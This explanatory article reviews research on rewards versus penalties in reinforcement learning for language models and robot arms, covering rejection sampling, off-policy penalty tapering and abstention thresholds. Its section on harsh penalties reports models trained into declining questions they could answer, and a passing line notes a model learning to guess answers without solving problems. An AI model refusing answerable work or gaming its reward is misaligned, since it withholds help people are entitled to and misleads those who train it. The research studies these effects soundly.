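Their second model, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length before answering, but they trained and tested it with that mode switched off. Penalty-only training raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, almost the 94.5% it scores with the mode switched on. Positive-only training didn't improve the score. The researchers' explanation is that rewards strengthened the way of answering that was already dominant, while penalties let a better one emerge. The model could already answer in that better way, so this result is weak evidence about models that lack the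 skill.

### Tests on other models

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with three models and a different set of mathematics problems. The combined method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each signal alone raised the training reward, but combining them raised it further. Penalty-only training matched DAPO at pass@32 but did not exceed it. A model taught to reason by copying solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 got worse with either signal alone and improved steadily only with both.

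The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed in a different way under each method. With rewards alone, its score dropped sharply, then recovered as it learned to guess answers without working through the problems. With penalties alone, its score fluctuated without lasting progress, and it eventually produced garbled characters. The penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens, and nothing stopped some of that probability from going to irrelevant ones.

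Tang and colleagues also counted how many short word sequences in each answer were new and how many had appeared in earlier correct answers. Penalty-only training produced the most new sequences, and positive-only training repeated the most from correct answers. They interpreted this as penalties encouraging exploration and positive-only training refining what already worked, although counting new sequences doesn't distinguish original ideas from nonsense.

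When Tang and colleagues varied the weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, weighting rewards half as much as penalties gave the best results on new problems. This weight isn't directly comparable with the tenth that Zhu and colleagues chose, because the scales differ. GRPO and DAPO adjust the scores so that rewards and penalties in each group have equal totals, whereas Zhu and colleagues score each answer +1 or −1 before weighting. If six of eight answers are right, their method applies a total reward of 0.6 and a total penalty of 2, a ratio of 0.3. Tang's team also tested Zhu's method, and on all three models its average over five tests was about one point higher than DAPO's.

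Small models give a different picture. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, trained three models on 1,800 school mathematics problems. One version of GRPO ignored every answer that scored below its group's average. They also tested rejection sampling, which keeps the best-scoring answers and trains the model to imitate them. These are averages over five English mathematics tests:

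| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without penalties | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 19.8 | 25.6 | 17.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 17.2 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 32.8 | 37.3 | 35.7 | 36.0 |

(The paper prints 13.4 for the untrained Llama model, but its five scores average 17.2.)

Without penalties, the smallest model ended up worse than it began, while the other two lost little. The scoring rules may partly explain this. An answer earned 1 point for being right and 0.1 for following the required format. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong but four have the right format, those four score above average, and GRPO's rescaling rewards them as strongly as it rewards right answers in a group where half are right. The rejection-sampling version kept the best answer to every problem, even if it was wrong. A weak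 model is more likely to get every answer wrong, so its "positive" examples would include more mistakes. Carrino and colleagues did not test penalties alone.

### The case for rejection sampling

On larger models, rejection sampling performs surprisingly close to methods that use penalties. Usually, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest as if an expert had written them. The 2025 paper *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* notes that this amounts to a simple policy-gradient method with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

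Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared it with other methods on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. They tuned each method separately and averaged the accuracy of single attempts over three tests:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 52.3 | 25.9 |
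| Rejection sampling with corrected updates | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| +1 for right answers, −1 for wrong ones | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| As above with ±1, but skipping problems with all answers right or all wrong | 56.4 | 28.5 |

The corrected version adjusts for how the model changes between writing an answer and learning from it, and limits the size of each update. It learned faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 rounds, but then its entropy ran low and GRPO overtook it.

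Plain penalties did worse than the corrected version on both models. Xiong and colleagues traced most of the damage to problems where every sampled answer was wrong. The ±1 method penalises all of those answers, although nothing suggests the model can produce a better one. GRPO scores them all 0, which accounts for most of its advantage over the ±1 method. Such problems may have been rarer in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, which would help explain why penalties worked there. Even before training, their model got at least one of eight answers right on 88% of the MATH test problems.

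These results are for single attempts, where positive-only training also did well for Zhu and colleagues. A developer who needs one good answer per question loses very little by using a method that only has to store right answers and imitate them.

### Learning from someone else's answers

Positive-only training has a stronger advantage when the model learns from old answers or from answers that another model wrote. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why. On a fixed collection of answers, simple ±1 training maximises

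(sum of log π over right answers) − (sum of log π over wrong answers)

where π is the probability the model gives each answer. The first sum has a ceiling. Raising a right answer from 10% to 100% adds 2.3, and then nothing more is possible. The second part has no ceiling, because every tenfold cut in a wrong answer's probability also adds 2.3. Penalties on a fixed answer therefore never stop, and they can ruin the model, as they did in the experiments on forgetting.

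Training only on correct answers removes the danger of penalizing wrong ones, but it wastes computation on hard problems, where most of the generated answers are wrong and get discarded. The model also stays close to whatever produced the data, which limits how much it can improve before it needs new samples.

Le Roux and colleagues therefore keep the penalties but multiply each one by

min(1, model's current probability ÷ probability under the source)

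If the model is now a hundredth as likely as the source to write a wrong answer, the penalty for that answer has a hundredth of its full weight. Right answers keep their full weight, because the same correction would make a rare right answer very slow to learn. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school mathematics from old data became substantially less accurate with plain penalties but kept improving with tapered ones. After several rounds and some selection of the training data, models of this size matched one with 70 billion parameters.

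*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) likewise finds that plain training on data from a poor source can converge to a poor policy, and recommends limiting each update or weighting the examples. Wrong answers from strong models could be especially valuable because they contain much good reasoning. *ReflectRL* (2026) notes that developers usually discard an expert model's failed solutions to hard problems, and proposes learning from them instead.

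### Which mistakes teach most

Mistakes that are almost right seem to be the most useful, at least when a model has to choose between given answers. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained two copies of a model on school science questions with four possible answers. One copy learned to produce right answers and the other learned to produce wrong ones. To answer a test question, the program took the option with the highest

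log(probability under the first copy) − log(probability under the second copy)

The base model, Mistral-7B, chose correctly 60% of the time. Training one copy on 6,615 right answers raised this to 66%, and subtracting the scores of a second copy, trained on wrong answers, raised it to 81%. Most of the gain came from increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 percentage points. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point. The right answers contributed little, since using the untrained model as the first copy worked nearly as well.

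The researchers then varied the wrong answers. For a question about which substance is a compound, "salt water" is a near miss, "reduce the energy requirements" comes from another science question, and "is playing the piano" from an unrelated test. Near misses helped most, but even the unrelated phrases raised accuracy to about 70%. A hundred wrong answers can't contain much science, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model had already learned the right answers but also assigned a lot of probability to plausible alternatives.

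The second copy learns to imitate mistakes, and the subtraction happens only at test time, so this isn't penalty training in the usual sense. Keeping the copies separate avoids the likelihood displacement that can occur when one network learns from both signals, but the method is hard to use for generating text.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested near misses in models that write full solutions. They first trained a separate model to be convincingly wrong. It earned the most for a well-formatted solution with a wrong answer, plus a bonus if other models judged the reasoning to be good. Its solutions mostly applied a false fact or theorem in an otherwise coherent argument, while ordinary wrong answers more often contained obvious gaps in logic. The researchers then paired these solutions with right answers and used DPO to train models that had already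 gone through reinforcement learning. These are averages over seven tests:

| Model | After reinforcement learning | Then DPO with ordinary wrong answers | Then DPO with plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

The averages printed in the paper are too low because it divides the sum of seven scores by eight. The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03%, but the scores show gains of only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The plausible mistakes clearly did less harm than ordinary ones, especially to the smallest model. It is much less clear whether they were worth training a second model for.

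### A robot arm that senses damage

Robots rarely start with anything like a language model's prior knowledge. In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) trained a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow to reach 1,000 targets. The arm received a reward when its hand came within 10 millimetres of a target, and a damage signal rose as a joint approached the end of its range. The researchers compared four set-ups, tuning each separately: reward alone, reward with the damage signal as a penalty, reward with the signal as an extra input to the network, and all of these together.

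Adding the penalty made learning about 44% slower, measured by total error during training. It also increased the damage signal during training by almost 50%, although the penalty was meant to keep the joints away from their limits. The final error was about the same as with reward alone. When the arm received the damage signal as an input instead of a penalty, it learned as fast as with reward alone, and its final error was 31% lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Using the signal as both a penalty and an input gave results during training between those of the two separate uses.

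The learning algorithm probably explains part of this. It has one network that estimates values and another that chooses movements, and it changes the movement network only when a movement turns out better than expected. When a joint enters the danger zone, the outcome is worse than expected, so the movement network does not change. When the joint leaves the zone, the outcome can be better than expected, and the network learns to repeat the escape. The penalty can therefore teach the arm to leave the danger zone without directly teaching it to stay out.

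Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues blame adding reward and penalty into one number. A reward of 100 with a penalty of 90 looks the same to the learner as a reward of 10 with no penalty. When the damage signal is an input, it stays separate from the reward. The signal gave the network no new information, because the network already received the joint angles, but it made the danger zone easier to recognise.

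The shape of the penalty might also have been at fault, so Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, in *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, tested four:

| Feedback | Total of average errors over training | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 1.17 m | 39 mm |
| With a penalty only at the joint limit | 1.43 m | 36 mm |
| With a penalty that rises steadily | 1.35 m | 33 mm |
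| With a penalty that starts abruptly (the original) | 1.69 m | 36 mm |
| With a smoother curve | 1.99 m | 24 mm |

Every penalty slowed learning, but none increased the final error. The smoothest penalty slowed it the most and had the lowest final error, though the differences in final error from reward alone were not statistically significant. Tamosiunaite and colleagues had found in 2009 that penalties at the joint limits sped up learning on a similar task. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suspect that this result was luck, because the 2009 experiment used a single starting position and target at a time and its settings were not tuned systematically.

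### How good the learner already is

A learner that usually fails has more to gain from its successes, and one that usually succeeds has more to gain from its failures. Information theory gives a rough measure of this. A verdict with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so an unexpected verdict carries more than an expected one. For 100 answers, the expected totals are:

| Share of answers that are right | Information in the "right" verdicts | Information in the "wrong" verdicts |
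|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 1.4 bits |
| 50% | 50 bits | 50 bits |
| 90% | 13.7 bits | 33.2 bits |

A beginner can't do much with a penalty, because it has no good alternative to switch to. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had good alternatives, and penalties alone were enough to make it use them. But a learner that never succeeds gets nothing from positive-only training either. It needs easier problems, demonstrations or more detailed feedback.

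The choice depends on more than the model's skill. The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions was the strongest of the three that Tang and colleagues tested, yet training it with only the positive signal or only the negative one made it worse. How people will use the model also matters. Positive-only training suits users who take the first answer, while penalties suit those who can generate hundreds of answers and check them, as with computer programs or formal proofs. If the training answers come from another model, imitating the correct ones is safer than using penalties, unless the penalties fade.

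When the model writes its own answers and a reliable verifier checks them, training with both rewards and penalties has usually worked best, with more weight on the penalties. The best order is less certain. Zhu and colleagues suggest starting with penalties alone to keep the model's answers varied, then adding rewards later, but Xiong and colleagues got their fastest early progress from rewards alone.

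## What goes wrong when penalties are too harsh?

If every attempt risks a penalty and inaction doesn't, an agent can get its best score by doing nothing. Large penalties also slow learning, as they did in the lava grid, but even an agent that learns quickly can end up useless. A language model may decline questions it could answer, and a robot may stand still instead of crossing a room.

### How sure a model has to be

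Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −c for a wrong answer. If its answer has a probability q of being right, answering has an expected score of q − c(1 − q). This is above 0 only if

q > c/(1 + c)

The threshold is 50% for c = 1, 75% for c = 3 and 90% for c = 9. The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it.

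Whether the result is useful caution or needless silence depends on c. Take 100 questions, and suppose the model has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 80% on another 30, and 30% on the rest:

| Penalty c | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 71 | 29 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 62 | 8 | 30 |
| 3 | 75% | 62 | 8 | 30 |
| 9 | 90% | 38 | 2 | 60 |
| 20 | 95.2% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

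A penalty of 1 prevents 21 mistakes and loses only 9 right answers. Raising it from 3 to 9 prevents 6 more mistakes but loses 24 more right answers, which is worthwhile only if a mistake does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true of questions about drug doses, but it is unlikely to be true of trivia questions. With a penalty of 20, the model doesn't answer any questions.

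*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes building this rule into the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model could only gain by guessing. The paper suggests telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. This is the same formula solved for c. (For a threshold of 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Because the ideal penalty depends on the application, the paper recommends that the threshold be written into each question.

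Stating a penalty doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to it. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), Mohamadi, Wang and Li warned 11 leading models of penalties of up to 100 points per mistake. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and still got more than 10% wrong. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B abstained when its confidence fell below about 39%, as if the penalty for a mistake were 0.63 points. When the instructions set a confidence threshold, it abstained somewhat too often because it gave its confidence too little weight.

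### From caution to silence

Training on the penalty has a much stronger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Only the penalty differed between copies. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

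Abstaining on every puzzle was a mistake even under the harsh penalty. A model that always abstains gets 0 points, while the copy trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.559 points per puzzle under a penalty of 20. That copy had also nearly stopped answering early in training. It abstained on 97% of easy puzzles after 80 training steps, but on only 10% by step 300.

The change was more gradual with a larger model on harder mathematics problems. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 6.25% to 2.75% but also reduced right answers from 87.6% to about 63%. The model lost about seven right answers for each mistake it avoided, which is a good trade if a mistake should really lose 10 points but a bad one if it should lose 5.

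Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why training would overshoot the threshold in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on half the training questions and a 20% chance on the other half, and c is 4. Answering earns an average of 0.75 points on the easy questions and loses an average of 3 on the hard ones, so the best policy is to answer only the easy ones. But if training mainly shifts a general tendency to answer, the losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones, and the model answers fewer of both.

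The model then has trouble recovering. As with single tokens, the training signal for a choice made with probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at p = 1%. A model that almost never answers gets almost no reward for the easy questions it would have answered correctly. Training usually includes a term that pulls the model back towards its original version, but the same p(1 − p) factor weakens that pull. Meanwhile, the average score rises from −1.125 to 0, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

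Che and colleagues tested this with trivia questions. They tracked 500 questions, not used in training, that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer reliably. In all three runs, the median probability that it would answer them fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from only the hard training questions, and the median stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, and it took more than 6,000 steps to start again.

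This is a clear case of over-refusal, in which a model declines requests it could have handled well. But the setting was artificial. The researchers chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and the model had to decide with its first token whether to answer or refuse. The experiment also used factual questions, so it doesn't show how often models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

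### Penalties that add up

A designer can also make training too harsh by adding several small penalties. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters to write social-media posts about news articles. A post typically earned 0.1 to 0.8 for resembling posts that had done well. The program subtracted between 0.1 and 0.3 for each of several faults, such as copying the prompt, repeating phrases or writing nearly the same post every time. Together, these penalties could remove 0.85, more than a post typically earned.

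A lively post that earned 0.5 but received three penalties of 0.2 would score −0.1, less than a dull post that earned 0.1 and received no penalties. The model fell back on copying its prompt, and then the fixed instructions that came with every training example, even though copying had its own penalty.

Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60% to 75% and recommend that the total penalty never exceed half of a typical reward. The evidence for this rule is thin. They describe one small model without a controlled comparison, and they also reworded the instructions. They report 0.85 as both the total that caused the problem and the total after the cut. Checking the total is still sensible, because a designer who sets each penalty separately can easily overlook it.

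Penalising visible signs of misconduct can also remove the signs more than the misconduct.

### Three ranges of safety penalty

In safety training, the penalty usually applies to harmful replies. In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used about 27,000 pairs of replies, labelled by which was more helpful and whether each was safe. Their method aims for the model that would maximise helpfulness minus a penalty C for every unsafe reply. They tried eight values of C between 5 and 50 on a model with half a billion parameters.

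With small penalties, the model stayed helpful but became only slightly safer. C = 30 gave the best balance. At 40 and above, helpfulness fell and the extra caution no longer made the replies safer.

The researchers think the model had begun to avoid anything risky, but they measured helpfulness and harmlessness, not refusals. Numerical instability could also explain the result. Their training formula contains the factor e^C, which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ at C = 40, and they warn that large values make training unstable. The three ranges come from a single small model, and the best value depends on the scale of the helpfulness reward, so a penalty of 30 has no special meaning in other setups.

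### Robots that stand still

The formula for answering questions also applies to a robot deciding whether to go through a narrow gap. If getting through earns 10 points and crashing loses 30, then c is 3 and the robot should try only if its chance of success is above 75%. A beginner that succeeds 60% of the time would lose 6 points per attempt on average. It does better by standing still, but then it doesn't get the practice that would raise its chance of success.

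Designers of navigation robots report this sort of behaviour. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), an agent learning to inspect objects often rotated in place until time ran out, although running out of time carried the same penalty as a collision. Discounting may partly explain this, since the timeout penalty can come much later than a collision penalty. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026) notes that robots that steer by skidding often freeze in tight spaces, rocking back and forth.

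A common remedy is to penalise inaction as well. *Sight Over Site* adds a penalty for staying in a small area for more than three steps. *X-NavDP* (2026) penalises a robot that moves less than 20 centimetres in six seconds, and ends the attempt after 12 seconds without movement. The paper on path deviation combines a penalty of 30 for a hard collision with a stall penalty that starts after one second and grows to at most 2.

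If doing nothing costs d, the threshold for acting becomes

q > (c − d)/(1 + c)

With c = 3, a penalty of 1 for inaction lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. A penalty of 3 lowers it to 0, and the robot would try every gap, however dangerous. If the robot can end the attempt itself, a penalty for standing still may also teach it to quit early. These three papers show that designers see a need to penalise inaction, but they are weak evidence that harsh collision penalties cause freezing, because robots also get stuck for other reasons. For language models, Mohamadi and colleagues leave a penalty for unnecessary abstention to future work.

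A crash can limit a robot's exploration even without a large penalty, because most training programs end the attempt and start again somewhere else. The robot then gets little practice with the obstacles it finds hardest. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) let simulated robots collide several times before a reset. The robots needed less experience to reach a given success rate, mainly early in training. Allowing only a few collisions helped most consistently.

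### Scaling the penalty

The penalty a designer sets isn't always the one the model learns from. GRPO divides the scores in each group of responses by their spread, so if a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, a wrong answer ends up with the same score whether its penalty, c, is 1 or 9. Che and colleagues calculated that once a model answers so rarely that each group contains at most one answer, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1. With c = 4.5, the model should answer only when it is more than 82% confident, but training would push it to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident, so a harsh penalty can produce too little caution.

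In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) wanted a single model to follow whatever confidence threshold the user sets. When they repeated an earlier method that had failed, the model abstained equally often at thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90%. They traced this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of answers. The division cancels the effect of the penalty's size unless a group includes correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare. Without the division, the penalties took effect, but the largest ones could dominate training.

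To fix this, the researchers multiply every score by 1 − t, where t is the threshold. At 90%, a right answer then scores 0.1 instead of 1, and a wrong one scores −0.9 instead of −9. The ratio of penalty to reward stays the same, so the threshold does too. Scaling from the start made it harder for the model to learn when to abstain, so they began with the full penalties and phased the scaling in.

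Across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% the user had asked for.

### Starting gently

A penalty that makes a less skilled model stop answering may suit a more skilled one. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems that it got right 70% of the time when it answered. At that success rate, answering everything breaks even at a penalty of about 2.3. The model kept answering with a penalty of about 2.9, but with one about four times the break-even value, it stopped almost entirely, even on problems it had always solved.

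They tested a gentler start on a logic task in which the model had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of rules. Saying yes without proof earned a guaranteed 0.6 points. If the statement didn't follow, the honest answer was to say no and list everything that did follow, which earned 0.83 points if a checker accepted the list and nothing otherwise. The guaranteed 0.6 has the same role as the 0 for abstaining, and the honest answer earns more on average only if the model's lists are right more than 72% of the time.

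The model started at 66%, but after three runs with these rewards from the beginning, it gave the honest answer in only 20% to 47% of the cases that called for it. Training the same model first with rewards only for answers it could prove raised its success rate to 77%. Three runs that continued from there with the less generous rewards ended between 78% and 82%.

For a model that can abstain, the equivalent is to start with a small penalty and raise it when the model's success rate exceeds the new threshold. Nobody has yet compared this directly with He and colleagues' schedule, which runs from harsh to mild. Bottman and Oblomkov wanted the model to keep trying while it improved, whereas He and colleagues wanted it to tell thresholds apart. The evidence for starting with a small penalty comes from small models on logic puzzles.

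Rewards that are too large cause the opposite error. In a related task, two models looked for bugs in short programs and earned a reward for each bug they demonstrated. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised that reward to about three times the break-even value, the share of correct programs recognised as correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

### A better alternative than silence

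Rewarding a safe alternative can reduce the pressure to take risks, but the alternative has to keep the model doing something useful. A reward for silence makes over-caution worse. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3 (c = 3), giving 0.4 points for "I don't know" raises the confidence the model needs before answering from 75% to 85%.

Che and colleagues instead have the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. The model loses (Y − r)² points for its report, where r is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 70% of the time, reporting 70% loses 0.21 points on average, while reporting 100% loses 0.30. The model therefore loses the fewest points on average by reporting its actual chance of being right. After training, a separate rule withholds answers whose reported confidence falls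 below a threshold, which the developer can change without retraining the model.

Training also needs to reward right answers. Otherwise, a model that is right 30% of the time could raise its score by always answering wrongly and reporting a confidence of 0. Che and colleagues prove that a reward of more than 1 point for each right answer removes this incentive, and they use 2 points.

With this scheme, the share of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers that were confident enough to show to a user rose from 47% to about 80%, unlike the earlier model, which had stopped answering. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the larger model had enough confidence to show 98% of its answers and reached 94% accuracy. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so it is unclear whether a model that states its confidence in words would do as well.

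Another option is to pass an unanswered question to a less cautious model. Mohamadi and colleagues tried their mathematics models in order, from the one trained with a penalty of 10 to the one trained with none, and used the first answer given. This chain got 90.0% of problems right and 10.0% wrong, averaging 1.58 attempts per problem. Leaving out the last model, whose training gave no incentive to abstain, reduced wrong answers to 6.9%, with 88.5% right and 4.6% unanswered.
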